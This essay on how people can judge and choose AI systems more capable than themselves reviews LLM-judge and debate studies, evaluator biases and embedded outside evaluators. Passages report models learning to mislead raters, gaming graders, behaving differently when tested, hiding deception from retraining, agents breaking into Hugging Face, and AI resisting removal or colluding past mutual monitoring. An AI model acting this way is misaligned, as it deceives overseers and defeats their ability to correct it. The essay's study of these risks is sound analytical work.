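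Pairwise judging failed badly in early 2025, when the study first included reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. In mathematics, the average squared error was 0.24 for three new non-reasoning models and 6.20 for five reasoning models. The judge underrated all five reasoning models by between two and three units. Hiding the reasoning from the judge roughly halved the error, but with so few models that could be chance.

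The judges seem to have had trouble with unfamiliar models rather than with better ones. In a separate test in science, the judges made larger errors on models about a year older or newer than themselves than on models about six months older or newer, with no clear difference between older and newer models. Human reviewers may have a similar weakness, since evaluators in Boudreau and colleagues' grant competition marked down highly novel proposals.

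### What a critic adds

Courts hear experts from both sides partly because each can expose the other's mistakes. In 2018, Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed something similar for AI, with strong systems debating in front of a weaker judge. Experiments since then have given mixed results. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) describes how debate helped when the judge couldn't see the decisive evidence, such as the passage a question was about, but added little when it could.

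Elasky and colleagues tested the second situation. A strong model solved a programming problem or a logic puzzle, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. In one version, called consultancy, the strong model argued for its solution unopposed. In the debate version, it also played a critic that could agree or disagree with the solution.

They scored the judges separately on recognising correct and incorrect solutions, then averaged the two scores. Each score is

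**2 × hits / (2 × hits + misses + false alarms)**

This stops a judge from scoring well by approving everything. If 74% of solutions are correct, a judge that approves them all is right 74% of the time but averages a score of only 0.43.

| Strong model and judge | Task | Solved alone by strong model | Solved alone by judge | Gain from debate | Judge checked the solution itself in debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
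| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 74% | 65% | 0.14 | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 63% | 13% | 0.14 | 91% |
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Logic | 61% | 29% | 0.16 | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 68% | 59% | 0.01 | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | 65% | 52% | 0.00 | 53% |

The last column covers a sample of the judges' correct verdicts. In the first three pairs, debate led judges to accept wrong solutions 7 to 10 percentage points less often, while they rejected correct ones about as often as before. By contrast, the opposing expert in Levett and Kovera's courtroom experiment only made mock jurors more sceptical in general.

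The expertise gap doesn't explain why debate failed in the other two pairs. On code, the gap between strong model and judge was about 9 percentage points in both the first pair and the gpt-oss pair. Elasky and colleagues found two other differences. In the pairs where debate failed, the critic was no better than the judge at recognising a wrong solution, so it had nothing useful to add. The judges in those pairs also often stopped checking solutions once a critic had spoken, and summarised the two sides instead. The gpt-oss judge checked for itself in 82% of correct verdicts under consultancy but only 31% in debate. The experiment can't show which difference matters more, because it had only five pairs and the two differences appeared together.

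The first pair also shows how far good advice can replace a judge's own ability. When Elasky and colleagues replaced the judge with a model as strong as the debaters, its score under consultancy rose from 0.69 to 0.81. In debate, the weaker judge scored 0.83 and the stronger one 0.84. A weak judge with a critic therefore did about as well as a strong judge without one. (The benefit depends partly on instructions, since a simpler prompt improved consultancy and cut the gain from debate in this pair from 0.14 to 0.07.)

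But wherever debate helped, the judge's score ended up within about 0.03 of the critic's own, so anyone who had adopted the critic's verdict would have done about as well. Judges in court are in a similar position when they appoint a neutral expert and nearly always follow the advice. Deferring to the critic works if the critic is honest and good at finding mistakes. Elasky and colleagues didn't train their models on the verdicts, and a critic trained to win might learn to persuade the judge instead of informing it.

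Most of the benefit came from the critic's first statement. Further rounds of rebuttal changed almost nothing. The researchers added a second independent consultant in two pairs, which brought no clear gain in one and made the judge worse in the other. A person choosing between AI answers could therefore get most of the benefit by asking another capable system to look for faults once and then checking the faults it reports.

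### When the judge is too weak, or the candidates too close

*Pretraining on the Test Set Is No Longer All You Need* (Cao and Zhao, 2025) used debates to rank models instead of marking single answers. One model defended the official answer to an exam question, another argued for a different answer, and a judge who hadn't seen the official answer picked the winner. Four models debated 50 questions in every pairing and in both roles, and the researchers repeated the tournament with seven judges. The table leaves out one judge, a retrained copy of Llama 3.1 8B, which gave almost the same results as the original.

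| Judge | Judge's own exam score | Wins for Mistral Large | GPT-4o mini | Mixtral 8×7B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 72% | 215 | 191 | 126 | 68 |
| Mistral Large | 70% | 209 | 176 | 122 | 93 |
| GPT-4o mini | 62% | 233 | 192 | 114 | 61 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 50% | 167 | 162 | 144 | 127 |
| Mixtral 8×7B | 38% | 202 | 190 | 127 | 81 |
| Mistral 7B | 34% | 150 | 151 | 150 | 149 |

Every judge except Mistral 7B ranked the four debaters in the order of their exam scores. Mixtral 8×7B could answer only 38% of the questions correctly itself, yet it separated the debaters almost as clearly as GPT-4o did. Llama 3.1 8B answered more correctly but separated the debaters much less clearly. It gave the top two 167 and 162 wins, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

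Mistral 7B's totals were nearly equal because it kept failing to give its verdict in the required format, and the software then awarded the debate to whichever model was defending the official answer. Each model defended that answer 150 times, so each got about 150 wins. We therefore can't tell from the totals whether Mistral 7B could recognise a better argument, or whether the candidates all seemed alike to it, as Plato predicted for a judge so far below them.

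Cao and Zhao's experiment doesn't support their conclusion that weak judges could use debates to assess even superintelligent systems. The debaters' exam scores ranged from 34% to 70%, so even the best debater was an ordinary system by today's standards, and no judge was much less capable than it.

Choosing an AI system is harder when several on the shortlist are good, as is usually the case. In *GAUGE*, Bodhwani, Tran and Wei (2026) examined a method companies use to select AI customer service agents. A language model plays the customer, each candidate system handles the conversation, and another language model scores the result. The researchers compared these scores with whether each system had completed the task, for example by changing the right booking in an airline's database. The judges were leading models, so they weren't necessarily weaker than the candidates.

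The main judge's scores ranked 25 versions of 14 models in almost the right order, with a rank correlation of 0.94. But when two systems' success rates differed by less than 10 percentage points, the judge preferred the worse one 31% of the time, compared with less than 1% for pairs further apart. These close pairs made up 55% of pairs among the top half of systems.

This is range restriction again, so the judge may not have become worse at judging. The success rates are also barely precise enough to detect a difference of less than 10 points, so in some pairs the system recorded as worse may really have been better. An error rate of 31% is still better than chance, but with so few models, the true rate could be anywhere from about 12% to 50%. A wrong choice between near-equals does little harm unless the two systems differ in some way that the test didn't measure.

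Bodhwani and colleagues also found that a judge favoured systems from its own developer by about 0.75 points on a seven-point scale. This bias can easily decide a close contest, so a company comparing two developers' systems shouldn't rely on a judge made by either.

### What people see in an AI's answer

AI developers have long trained models on human ratings, which reward a model for whatever impresses the rater. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen et al., 2024) showed that after such training, models were no better at answering questions about long texts or at programming, but were better at convincing people that they were right. Evaluators working under a time limit accepted wrong answers more often than before, by about 24 percentage points for the reading questions and 18 for programming.

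These models were much weaker than today's, and training has changed. Elasky and colleagues note that models now rival the best humans in fields where a program can check the answer. In creative writing or experimental design, training still relies largely on ratings from human experts or other models, so it still rewards models for impressing the rater.

In GAUGE, three people rated 150 of the customer service conversations without knowing which system was involved. They agreed well with each other, but 57.5% of the conversations they found satisfactory had failed to do what the customer wanted. The failure rate in the whole sample was almost the same, at 57.3%, so a satisfactory rating did not help identify the successful conversations. Among the conversations with deliberately weakened systems, the one rated highest had broken off in the middle of the task.

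A language model that saw only the conversation, and rated it as a customer would, did hardly better. Another that also saw the task and the system's actions behind the scenes was much more useful. Of the conversations it approved, 20% had failed, compared with 40% of all conversations in that sample. Bodhwani and colleagues conclude that reliability depends on what evidence a judge has, not on how capable it is. Evidence probably does matter a great deal, but the judges' instructions also differed, since the first had to say how the conversation felt and the second had to assess whether the task was complete.

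Knowing the subject helps people resist an AI's confident judgments, or at least makes them less willing to change their minds. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (Hwang, Naik and colleagues, 2026), five people with advanced degrees judged long AI-written reports on scientific questions. Some questions were close to their field, and they had written others themselves about topics they knew intimately. An AI judge marked which paragraphs were irrelevant. The experts then reviewed 151 paragraphs on which they had disagreed with the AI, and saw its reasons where available.

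The experts insisted on their own verdict in only 15 to 17% of cases, whether or not the topic was in their closest area of expertise. They switched to the AI's verdict more often when the topic was outside that area, and called the disagreement a matter of taste more often when it was inside. Nobody established who was right, so some of the switching may have been sensible. The statistical test also treated the 151 decisions as independent, although only five people made them.

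Hwang and colleagues suggest that AI judges resemble researchers with general knowledge of a field more than specialists in the exact topic. The AI's overall scores agreed with the experts' preferences in 65% of 60 comparisons near the experts' field and 57% of 75 comparisons on their own topics. With so few comparisons, that difference could be chance. They also found that two experts agreed on 73% of comparisons between a strong and a weak system, but only 55% between the two best systems. This finding is more convincing because it matches GAUGE.

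Junior and senior researchers may also prefer different systems. In *CLINB* (Huebscher, Mach et al., 2025), climate researchers compared answers to questions that users had asked a climate chatbot. The answers came from four AI models and from people with AI help. A group of mostly PhD students and postdocs ranked GPT-5 last of these five sources, while six senior academics ranked it second. Both groups ranked Claude Opus 4.1 first. Based on their ratings, the junior group would prefer an answer from Claude Opus 4.1 to one from GPT-5 about 77% of the time, and the senior group about 65%.

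Huebscher and colleagues suspect that the junior researchers preferred what they were used to. The juniors had worked with Google's Gemini earlier in the project, whereas GPT-5 wrote tersely, with more mathematics and fewer pictures. If so, they were penalising GPT-5 for its style, much like the AI judges that underrated the first reasoning models.

But the evidence for the seniors' ranking is thin. They judged only 72 comparisons, and the margins of error on their ratings exceed 100 points, while GPT-5 was 130 points above the last source. The researchers also drew these comparisons from cases where the juniors had disagreed with an AI judge, so almost anyone else's verdicts would have looked closer to the AI's than the juniors' did. The AI judge's agreement with the seniors isn't independent support either, because the AI used marking guides that the senior academics had finalised.

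Neither study compared experts with lay people. When people choose an AI system for work they can't do themselves, most of them know less about that work than a climate student knows about climate science, so they may rely on style even more.

### Grading real work

An employer can look past first impressions by giving candidates a work sample and grading the results against a professional standard. *EuroExec* (Arnal, Denfir and colleagues, 2026) did this with AI models. At Sovrano AI, 47 business experts wrote 413 problems based on real cases and spent more than 4,000 hours grading six models' answers. Two experts grading the same pair of answers ranked them in the same order only about two thirds of the time. But the grades averaged over all the problems clearly separated each model from the next, and the researchers calculate that 150 problems would have been enough. The ranking may not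 hold in ordinary use, because a model may behave differently when it detects that it is being tested.

DeepSeek v4-Pro, used as an AI judge, put the models in the same order as the experts did but exaggerated the differences. The experts' average grades ran from 3.0 for the worst model to 4.1 for the best, and the AI's from 2.7 to 4.5. A company could use either set of grades to pick the best model, but the AI's would mislead it about whether that model is worth a much higher price.

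Human experts' answers met the pass mark 92% of the time on a subset of 33 problems, compared with 57% for the best model on the full set. That comparison is unfair to the models, because the experts had written both the questions they answered and the checklists used to grade the answers.

### When the candidate corrects the answer key

Checklists and answer keys can be wrong. Elasky and colleagues also ran their debates on BigCodeBench, a set of programming tasks with automatic tests for correctness. The models' arguments exposed cases where the tests didn't match the task description, and the researchers used these cases to build a revised version of the benchmark.

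A flawed answer key limits the best candidate's score. If 10% of the answers in the key are wrong, a flawless system will score 90%, while a worse system that makes the same mistakes as the person who wrote the key could score 100%. The grammar marker who uses her own answers as the key creates the same problem, except that here an expert wrote the key.

A mistake in an answer key is often much easier to confirm than to find. Once someone has pointed to a test that contradicts the task description, a competent programmer can compare the two. But graders tend to recheck the answers they have marked wrong. If a system makes the same mistake as the key, they mark the answer right and nobody looks at it again. This rechecking can only raise a system's score, so a fair comparison of two systems would also recheck a sample of the answers marked correct.

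### Proofs that a computer can check

In mathematics, a judge can sometimes do without an answer key by using Lean, a computer program that checks proofs written in a formal language. The prover states a theorem precisely and writes out the proof in enough detail for Lean to confirm that every step follows from the axioms and from results it has already checked. The check requires no insight into the subject. Lean checks a mathematician's proof roughly as the dictionary checked a Boggle player's words, and it works just as well if the prover is far more capable than anyone who reads the proof.

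Checking proofs in Lean removes much of the risk in choosing between systems by the theorems they prove. A sign error can be hard to spot in a long argument, but Lean rejects any step that doesn't follow.

Lean doesn't check whether the formal statement matches what the mathematician meant. If someone asks for a proof that every number with a certain property is prime, but carelessly defines the property so that no number has it, the statement is true only because there are no such numbers, and Lean will accept a proof of it. A familiar-looking equation can also mean something unexpected. If the author declares its numbers to be natural numbers, which can't be negative, Lean evaluates 3 − 5 as 0.

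Someone who understands the subject therefore has to read the statement and its definitions. This is usually far less work than reading the proof, and it takes less ability than finding one. A mathematician who could never have solved a problem can still tell whether the formal version matches her problem. When a system gives its proof only in ordinary mathematical language, a mathematician has to follow the argument.

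## How should people choose AI systems more capable than themselves?

A mathematician can use an AI system's proof without trusting the system if the proof checker Lean accepts it, because the proof is then correct whatever the system was trying to achieve. But a company that lets an AI system run its accounts has to trust it, because the system will make thousands of decisions that nobody checks. A successor system is an AI system that takes over a role from people, or from an earlier AI system, and is more capable at it than they are. A company choosing one could start by treating it like any other job applicant.

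### Where an AI system is easier to judge than a person

A firm hiring a bookkeeper might test each applicant with an afternoon's work, but it can test two AI systems on the same 10,000 sets of accounts. Suppose one system gets 80% of them right and the other 78%. After 1,000 tasks each, the better system will be ahead about 86% of the time, and after 10,000 it will almost always be ahead. This is much more precise than testing human applicants, but the precision only helps if the tasks resemble the real job and somebody can mark the answers.

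The firm also gets a copy of the system it tested, whereas a professor hired from a top department leaves behind the colleagues who helped her succeed. But copies share their mistakes. If a hundred bookkeepers each misread a different tax rule, someone will probably notice that their accounts disagree. A hundred copies of one system that misread the same rule will produce matching accounts that are all wrong, and averaging their answers won't remove the error.

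Evaluators can sometimes read the reasoning a model writes out as it works through a problem, which gives them an advantage over hiring committees, who can't read a candidate's thoughts. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes an exercise in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, access to their most capable internal models, including this raw reasoning. But the advantage is shrinking. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported in December 2026 that leading models are becoming harder to monitor, partly because they solve more hard problems without writing out their reasoning.

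A disappointing system is also easy to replace at first. A trial period costs little because the firm can go back to its bookkeepers. Going back costs much more once the bookkeepers have found other jobs and the firm has rebuilt its payroll and tax returns around the system. To still be able to go back, the firm would have to keep employing a few people who can do the accounts by hand.

### A good worker with bad aims

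Nearly all the research on choosing people is about competence. Much less of it is about trustworthiness, meaning whether they will do the job honestly when nobody is looking. A bookkeeper who plans to embezzle can still do the sample accounts perfectly. Employers mostly rely on references, audits, the law and the fact that most people have a reputation to lose, rather than trying to detect such people at the interview.

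An AI system could have bad aims without anyone intending it, because training can reward it for impressing a grader. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, summarises its earlier work with OpenAI in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). The two organisations found that models can increasingly favour the grader's preferences over users' instructions or the stated preferences of OpenAI's leadership as this kind of training progresses, and that models behave differently when they are aware of being evaluated.

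Job applicants also know they are being tested and behave better in interviews than at work. But an employer can watch an employee for years in situations that are clearly not interviews. A developer has to learn most of what it wants to know about a model before relying on it, and many of its tests are easy to recognize as tests.

Awareness of being tested damages evidence about trustworthiness more than evidence about competence. A system can't solve a problem that is too hard for it just because it knows someone is watching, though it might pretend to be less capable than it is. It can easily behave well for the length of a test. Suppose that before any testing, a system has a probability *p* of having bad aims, and that a system with bad aims would pass the tests with probability *q*. If systems with good aims always pass, then

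**chance of bad aims after passing = pq / (pq + 1 − p)**

The table uses an invented *p* of 10%. In the middle column, each test catches half of the systems with bad aims, independently of the other tests. In the right-hand column, one in five of those systems recognises every test and behaves well in all of them.

| Tests passed | Chance of bad aims, no system recognises tests | Chance of bad aims, one in five recognises them |
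|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 5.3% | 6.3% |
| 5 | 0.3% | 2.4% |
| 20 | under 0.001% | 2.2% |

In the right-hand column, the chance never falls below 2.2%, no matter how many tests the system passes. Lowering it further requires a different kind of evidence, such as records of how the developer trained the system or how it behaved in real use.

When choosing people, the usual remedy is to rely on a long track record, but a new version of an AI system doesn't have one. Its predecessor's record is some evidence, but it goes out of date quickly. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on 5 November 2026, assessed the models Anthropic had on 15 July. After sixteen weeks, an AI company may be using a different model, a problem that doesn't arise when a committee assesses a person.

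Developers also measure alignment, which is how well their models' behaviour matches what they intended. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) points out that it is hard to tell whether a company's training just taught its models to game these measures. There are no settled methods for finding out whether a powerful system might try to undermine human control. A firm could ask another AI system to judge the candidate, and weaker AI judges have ranked competence surprisingly well. But a judge trained the same way might share any bad aims the candidate has, and so have no reason to report them.

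### When is a handover safer than human oversight?

The highest-stakes version of this choice is whether AI developers should let AI systems take over the research that makes later AI systems safe. AI systems could take over this research without anyone deciding that they should. Suppose AI agents finish 10,000 research tasks a day, each of which would take a person four hours. Checking each result for one minute would take 21 people working eight hours a day, and one minute is hardly enough to find a subtle mistake. People might still approve every result while having almost no influence on whether the research was sound.

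Some AI safety researchers argue that a deliberate handover to AI agents can be the safer option if the agents are more trustworthy than the people they replace and more capable at everything the job requires. The agents are compared with people because human overseers aren't perfectly safe either. People leak secrets, make mistakes and start to ignore alarms that keep going off.

The developer could check capability much as an employer would. Its experts could question the agents at length, work with them for several months and see whose suggestions turn out better. The developer could also train an agent without any of the safety research published in 2024, then see whether it rediscovers the results, and how fast. This would be a work sample covering a year of research, but training a model specially for it would be very expensive. Supporters of a handover expect this condition to be fairly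 easy to check because it concerns only what the agents can do. That seems a little optimistic for skills that have no answer key, such as noticing where a research plan might be wrong.

The condition on trust is harder, and its supporters offer four arguments that could be combined.

The main argument is that the agents behave well in tests that closely resemble the job, and aren't faking. A system that is really trying to behave well has no reason to change when the job starts, so a sudden change would be surprising unless it had been pretending. The argument therefore depends on being able to detect pretence.

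Another argument is that even if the agents' aims aren't good, the developer could have them monitor each other, so that several would have to misbehave at about the same time to do any harm. Supporters compare this to unpopular dictators such as Nicolae Ceaușescu, who stayed in power in Romania for years because the people who hated him couldn't easily coordinate against him. The comparison is weaker if the agents are copies of each other. Four checks that each fail one time in ten would all fail together one time in 10,000 if the failures were unrelated, but might do so one time in ten if identical agents ran them. Even the supporters regard mutual monitoring as a second line of defence, since capable enough agents would eventually get round it.

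The developer could also ask AI agents to investigate, under human supervision, whether a handover would be safe. The agents might do the equivalent of several years of research and conclude that further work would hardly change the answer. People couldn't read all of it, but they could read a sample of the records, raise objections and see whether the agents had already considered them. This might work well if the research breaks down into small pieces that a person can check, but it would fare badly if the important mistake lay in how the pieces fit together.

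Finally, the developer could give agents a reason to behave well by rewarding those that report misconduct, as employers do. This would work only if the agents believed the developer's promises and responded to incentives roughly as people do. We know much less about what would deter an AI system than about what a bookkeeper wants and fears.

Critics object that the main argument assumes what it needs to show. If people can't tell good safety arguments from bad ones, training an AI on their approval will produce arguments they approve of, whether or not those arguments are good. If a foundation ran an essay competition to find out what it was getting wrong, and the judges always gave the prize to the most reassuring entry, an AI trained on their verdicts would learn to write reassuring essays. Supporters reply that people can instead train an AI to revise its views in response to evidence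 as reasonable people do, then let it think for much longer than any person could. This helps, because recognising reasonable thinking is easier than knowing the right conclusion. But the judges still have to recognise it, and they could fail for the same reason they picked the wrong essays.

A related objection is that when a test catches a model reasoning deceptively, the developer will probably retrain the model until it passes. The model may then have stopped deceiving, or it may have learned to hide its deception from that test. The developer can keep a separate test out of training and use it only to check the result. This is sound practice, but the separate test also becomes less independent each time the developer changes its methods in response to the results.

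### Moving in small steps

People can use a stepwise handover, in which they check a system only slightly more capable than they are, and that system helps to build and check the next. This way, no person or system has to judge one far above its own level. For example, a system that can do what a researcher does in three months might produce one that can do six months' work. Six doublings from three months would reach sixteen years' work.

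The trouble is that mistakes can add up. If each step has a 95% chance of producing a trustworthy system, six steps in a row will succeed 74% of the time. Supporters reply that mistakes needn't accumulate if each system also repairs faults it inherits, as a ball nudged up the side of a bowl rolls back to the middle. We can describe this by measuring how far a system's aims have drifted from what people wanted:

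**new drift = share of old drift left uncorrected × old drift + drift added by this step**

If every step adds one unit of drift and nobody corrects any of it, the total after six steps is 6. If each system instead removes half of the drift it inherits, the total levels off at 2. So correction can be far from perfect and still keep drift within limits, as long as the steps are small and a drift of 2 is tolerable.

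Nobody knows whether AI systems would correct themselves in this way. A system whose aims have shifted might see the shift as an improvement and deliberately pass it on to its successor. In the earlier example of a line of choosers, a weak first chooser did little lasting harm because every chooser picked from the same pool of candidates. An AI system that trains its own successor also creates the pool, so one bad system could make all the later ones bad too.

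For trust to carry over from one AI system to the next, the first system must be trustworthy and not just well behaved in tests. Each system must also try to choose a trustworthy successor, be able to tell whether it is trustworthy, and not share its blind spots. People can check the first system's trustworthiness directly, but after that they depend on the systems, so they have good reason to spend most of their effort on the first handover.

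Another objection is that the steps may not be small. Some work has to happen in order, so several copies of the three-month system may not always be able to do and check six months' work together, as supporters suggest they could. Ten people with three months each can't always replace one person who has had six months to think, and a successor might have ideas that none of its predecessors could follow.

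### Outsiders inside the companies

Developers already choose successor systems whenever they let a new model help build the next one. They profit from deciding that a model is safe, so they have a reason to be lenient. Outside evaluators used to see a model only when it was nearly ready for release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why that is too late: companies use models internally long before releasing them, the risk depends on a company's procedures as well as on the model, and a model that recognises a test may behave differently in it. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Apollo notes that tests of the finished model could not have caught the causes of this incident, because they arose earlier in development.

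In October 2026, Anthropic gave six METR staff access to its internal tools similar to what its own employees have. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists what evaluators need, including expertise in how AI tests can go wrong and independence, such as not owning shares in the company they assess. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic can't veto METR's conclusions, but EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that it can require METR to remove certain sensitive information.

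A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced narrower arrangements with four organisations. Apollo has six people there for four months, looking for signs that models might covertly work against their developers. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project to find out how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception and reward hacking (scoring well without doing the intended task). METR will examine OpenAI's largest training run of its kind. Goodfire will study the insides of models, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers, which Mowshowitz (2026) compares to contract work in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

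In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators access like an employee's. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of an AI safety research group, says that only two of the four evaluators seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. She thinks conversations matter because employees can point out what evaluators have missed. OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for such work and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Under terms that Mowshowitz quotes, Apollo can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

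There is some evidence that outsiders notice things a developer has missed. METR (2026) reviewed an Anthropic report which concluded that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or a weaker model, automating research. The report relied partly on a survey of how staff used the model. METR objected that the sample was too small and the questions too coarse, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed with the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests. In the November review, METR again agreed that the risk had been low, but thought Anthropic's models might plausibly have crossed one of the company's own early warning thresholds. These disagreements make METR's agreement more informative, since an evaluator who approved everything would provide no information.

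But outsiders have to take much of METR's judgement on trust. The evaluators could publish their main conclusions about risk in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic removed most of the evidence they had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers. That may well be the reason, but a reader who can't see the evidence is in the same position as a hospital board listening to a surgeon. Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident, argues that publishing more evidence would let other scientists judge the evaluators and make it harder for companies to get away with choosing friendly ones.

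Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it isn't. By METR's own account, some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges thinks an accountant with similar ties might have to refuse an audit. Anthropic can also withdraw any authority METR has over it. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but a bank can't ask its supervisors to leave.

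Funding raises a similar problem. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic says that it and Accenture, a consulting firm, each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for this work. Anthropic also accepts that nobody has settled how to pay for independent evaluation. Much less money was at stake for the forensic experts who leaned towards whichever side they thought had hired them. A court at least hears an expert from the other side, but a developer that picks its own evaluators has no opponent to bring one. It would help if somebody else chose the evaluators, perhaps by lot from a list of qualified organisations.

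No one knows how well embedded evaluators can spot untrustworthy systems. Researchers could measure this by borrowing the idea of seed questions. They could train some models to have a hidden bad aim, mix them with ordinary models and see which ones the evaluators catch. A team that missed most of the planted aims could still be useful for finding careless surveys, but its approval would be weak evidence about a model's aims.

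### Waiting periods and limits

A developer could also wait before relying on a new system. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) argues that the risk depends partly on whether developers are willing, or required, to hold a model back when something looks wrong. *AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new frontier model can help improve the next one. Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a 14-day wait and is delaying the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks.

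The length of the wait matters a lot for problems that appear only occasionally. The table shows the chance of seeing at least one incident during the wait, using invented rates and assuming incidents happen at random.

| Wait | One incident every 30 days on average | One every 300 days |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 37% | 5% |
| 60 days | 86% | 18% |
| 90 days | 95% | 26% |

A wait of 14 days would miss even the more frequent problem most of the time. The amount of use and study also matters, since a company that runs a thousand copies and has many people studying them will see more in two weeks than one that leaves the model idle for three months. A system that deliberately behaves well until the wait ends may show no problems in either case, but the wait would still give evaluators time to study how the developer trained the system.

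Some critics don't want AI companies to make these decisions at all. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes serious harm more likely but objects to letting the industry regulate itself. Karpf also notes that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow. A legal waiting period would answer part of this objection because it would bind Anthropic too, but somebody independent would still have to check that companies complied.

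Altman and Greg Brockman, also of OpenAI, proposed at the end of November 2026 that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A developer would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before passing each limit. This would keep the expertise gap small enough that people could still judge the systems, or at least stop it from growing before people were ready.

Such limits need a measure of ability, and OpenAI suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Lower figures are better, and a perplexity of 4 means that the model is, in effect, as unsure as if it were choosing among four equally likely words. In December, Jared Kaplan of Anthropic published his company's figures but criticised the measure. He argued that it misses much of what makes models capable, that developers could easily game it, and that it would push them towards more reinforcement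 learning, which is training by reward. Like the publication count, perplexity could become a worse measure of ability once it is used as a target. If a limit applies only to prediction, developers will improve whatever it doesn't cover. More training by reward would be a bad result, since it can also teach models to please the grader. Even a perfect measure of ability wouldn't show whether a system was trustworthy, so the limits depend on how well somebody can assess the safeguards.

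### Should an AI system ever have the final say?

In November 2026, Axios reported that some Anthropic employees think humanity will hand decision-making power to superintelligent AI, and in many cases should. Altman and Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, both supported keeping people in charge. Anthropic said it trains its models not to undermine human oversight. Amodei told Newsweek it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will, and said AI should remain subject to democratic processes. He distinguished between an AI that governs society and one that completes a task, such as driving a car. Axios stood by its report.

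Forethought, a research group, has published some of the arguments for handing decisions over to AI systems. On several plausible views, a way of deciding is desirable if it produces good decisions, whether or not everyone has a vote. Without a handover, the future may turn out much worse than it could have been. People could also keep control of the decisions they care about most and leave those about distant parts of the universe to AI systems.

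Many people would reject the first argument because they think even a wise government needs the consent of those it governs. But even someone who cares only about good decisions would need to know that the AI's decisions are better. That is harder to judge than a new surgeon's work, because patients can see whether they recover, while voters disagree about what a good society looks like and so would disagree about whether the AI had produced one. An AI that could prevent its own removal would also end the trial period permanently, and people can correct a bad appointment only if they can end it.

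Amodei's distinction is useful, but a series of delegated tasks can gradually turn into government. A finance minister might let a system draft one budget, then every budget, signing each one. Once the officials who could have written a budget have retired and the minister can't tell a good draft from a bad one, the system decides the budget even though she still signs it. To keep real control, she would have to go on employing some officials who can write a budget and have them write one themselves from time to time.
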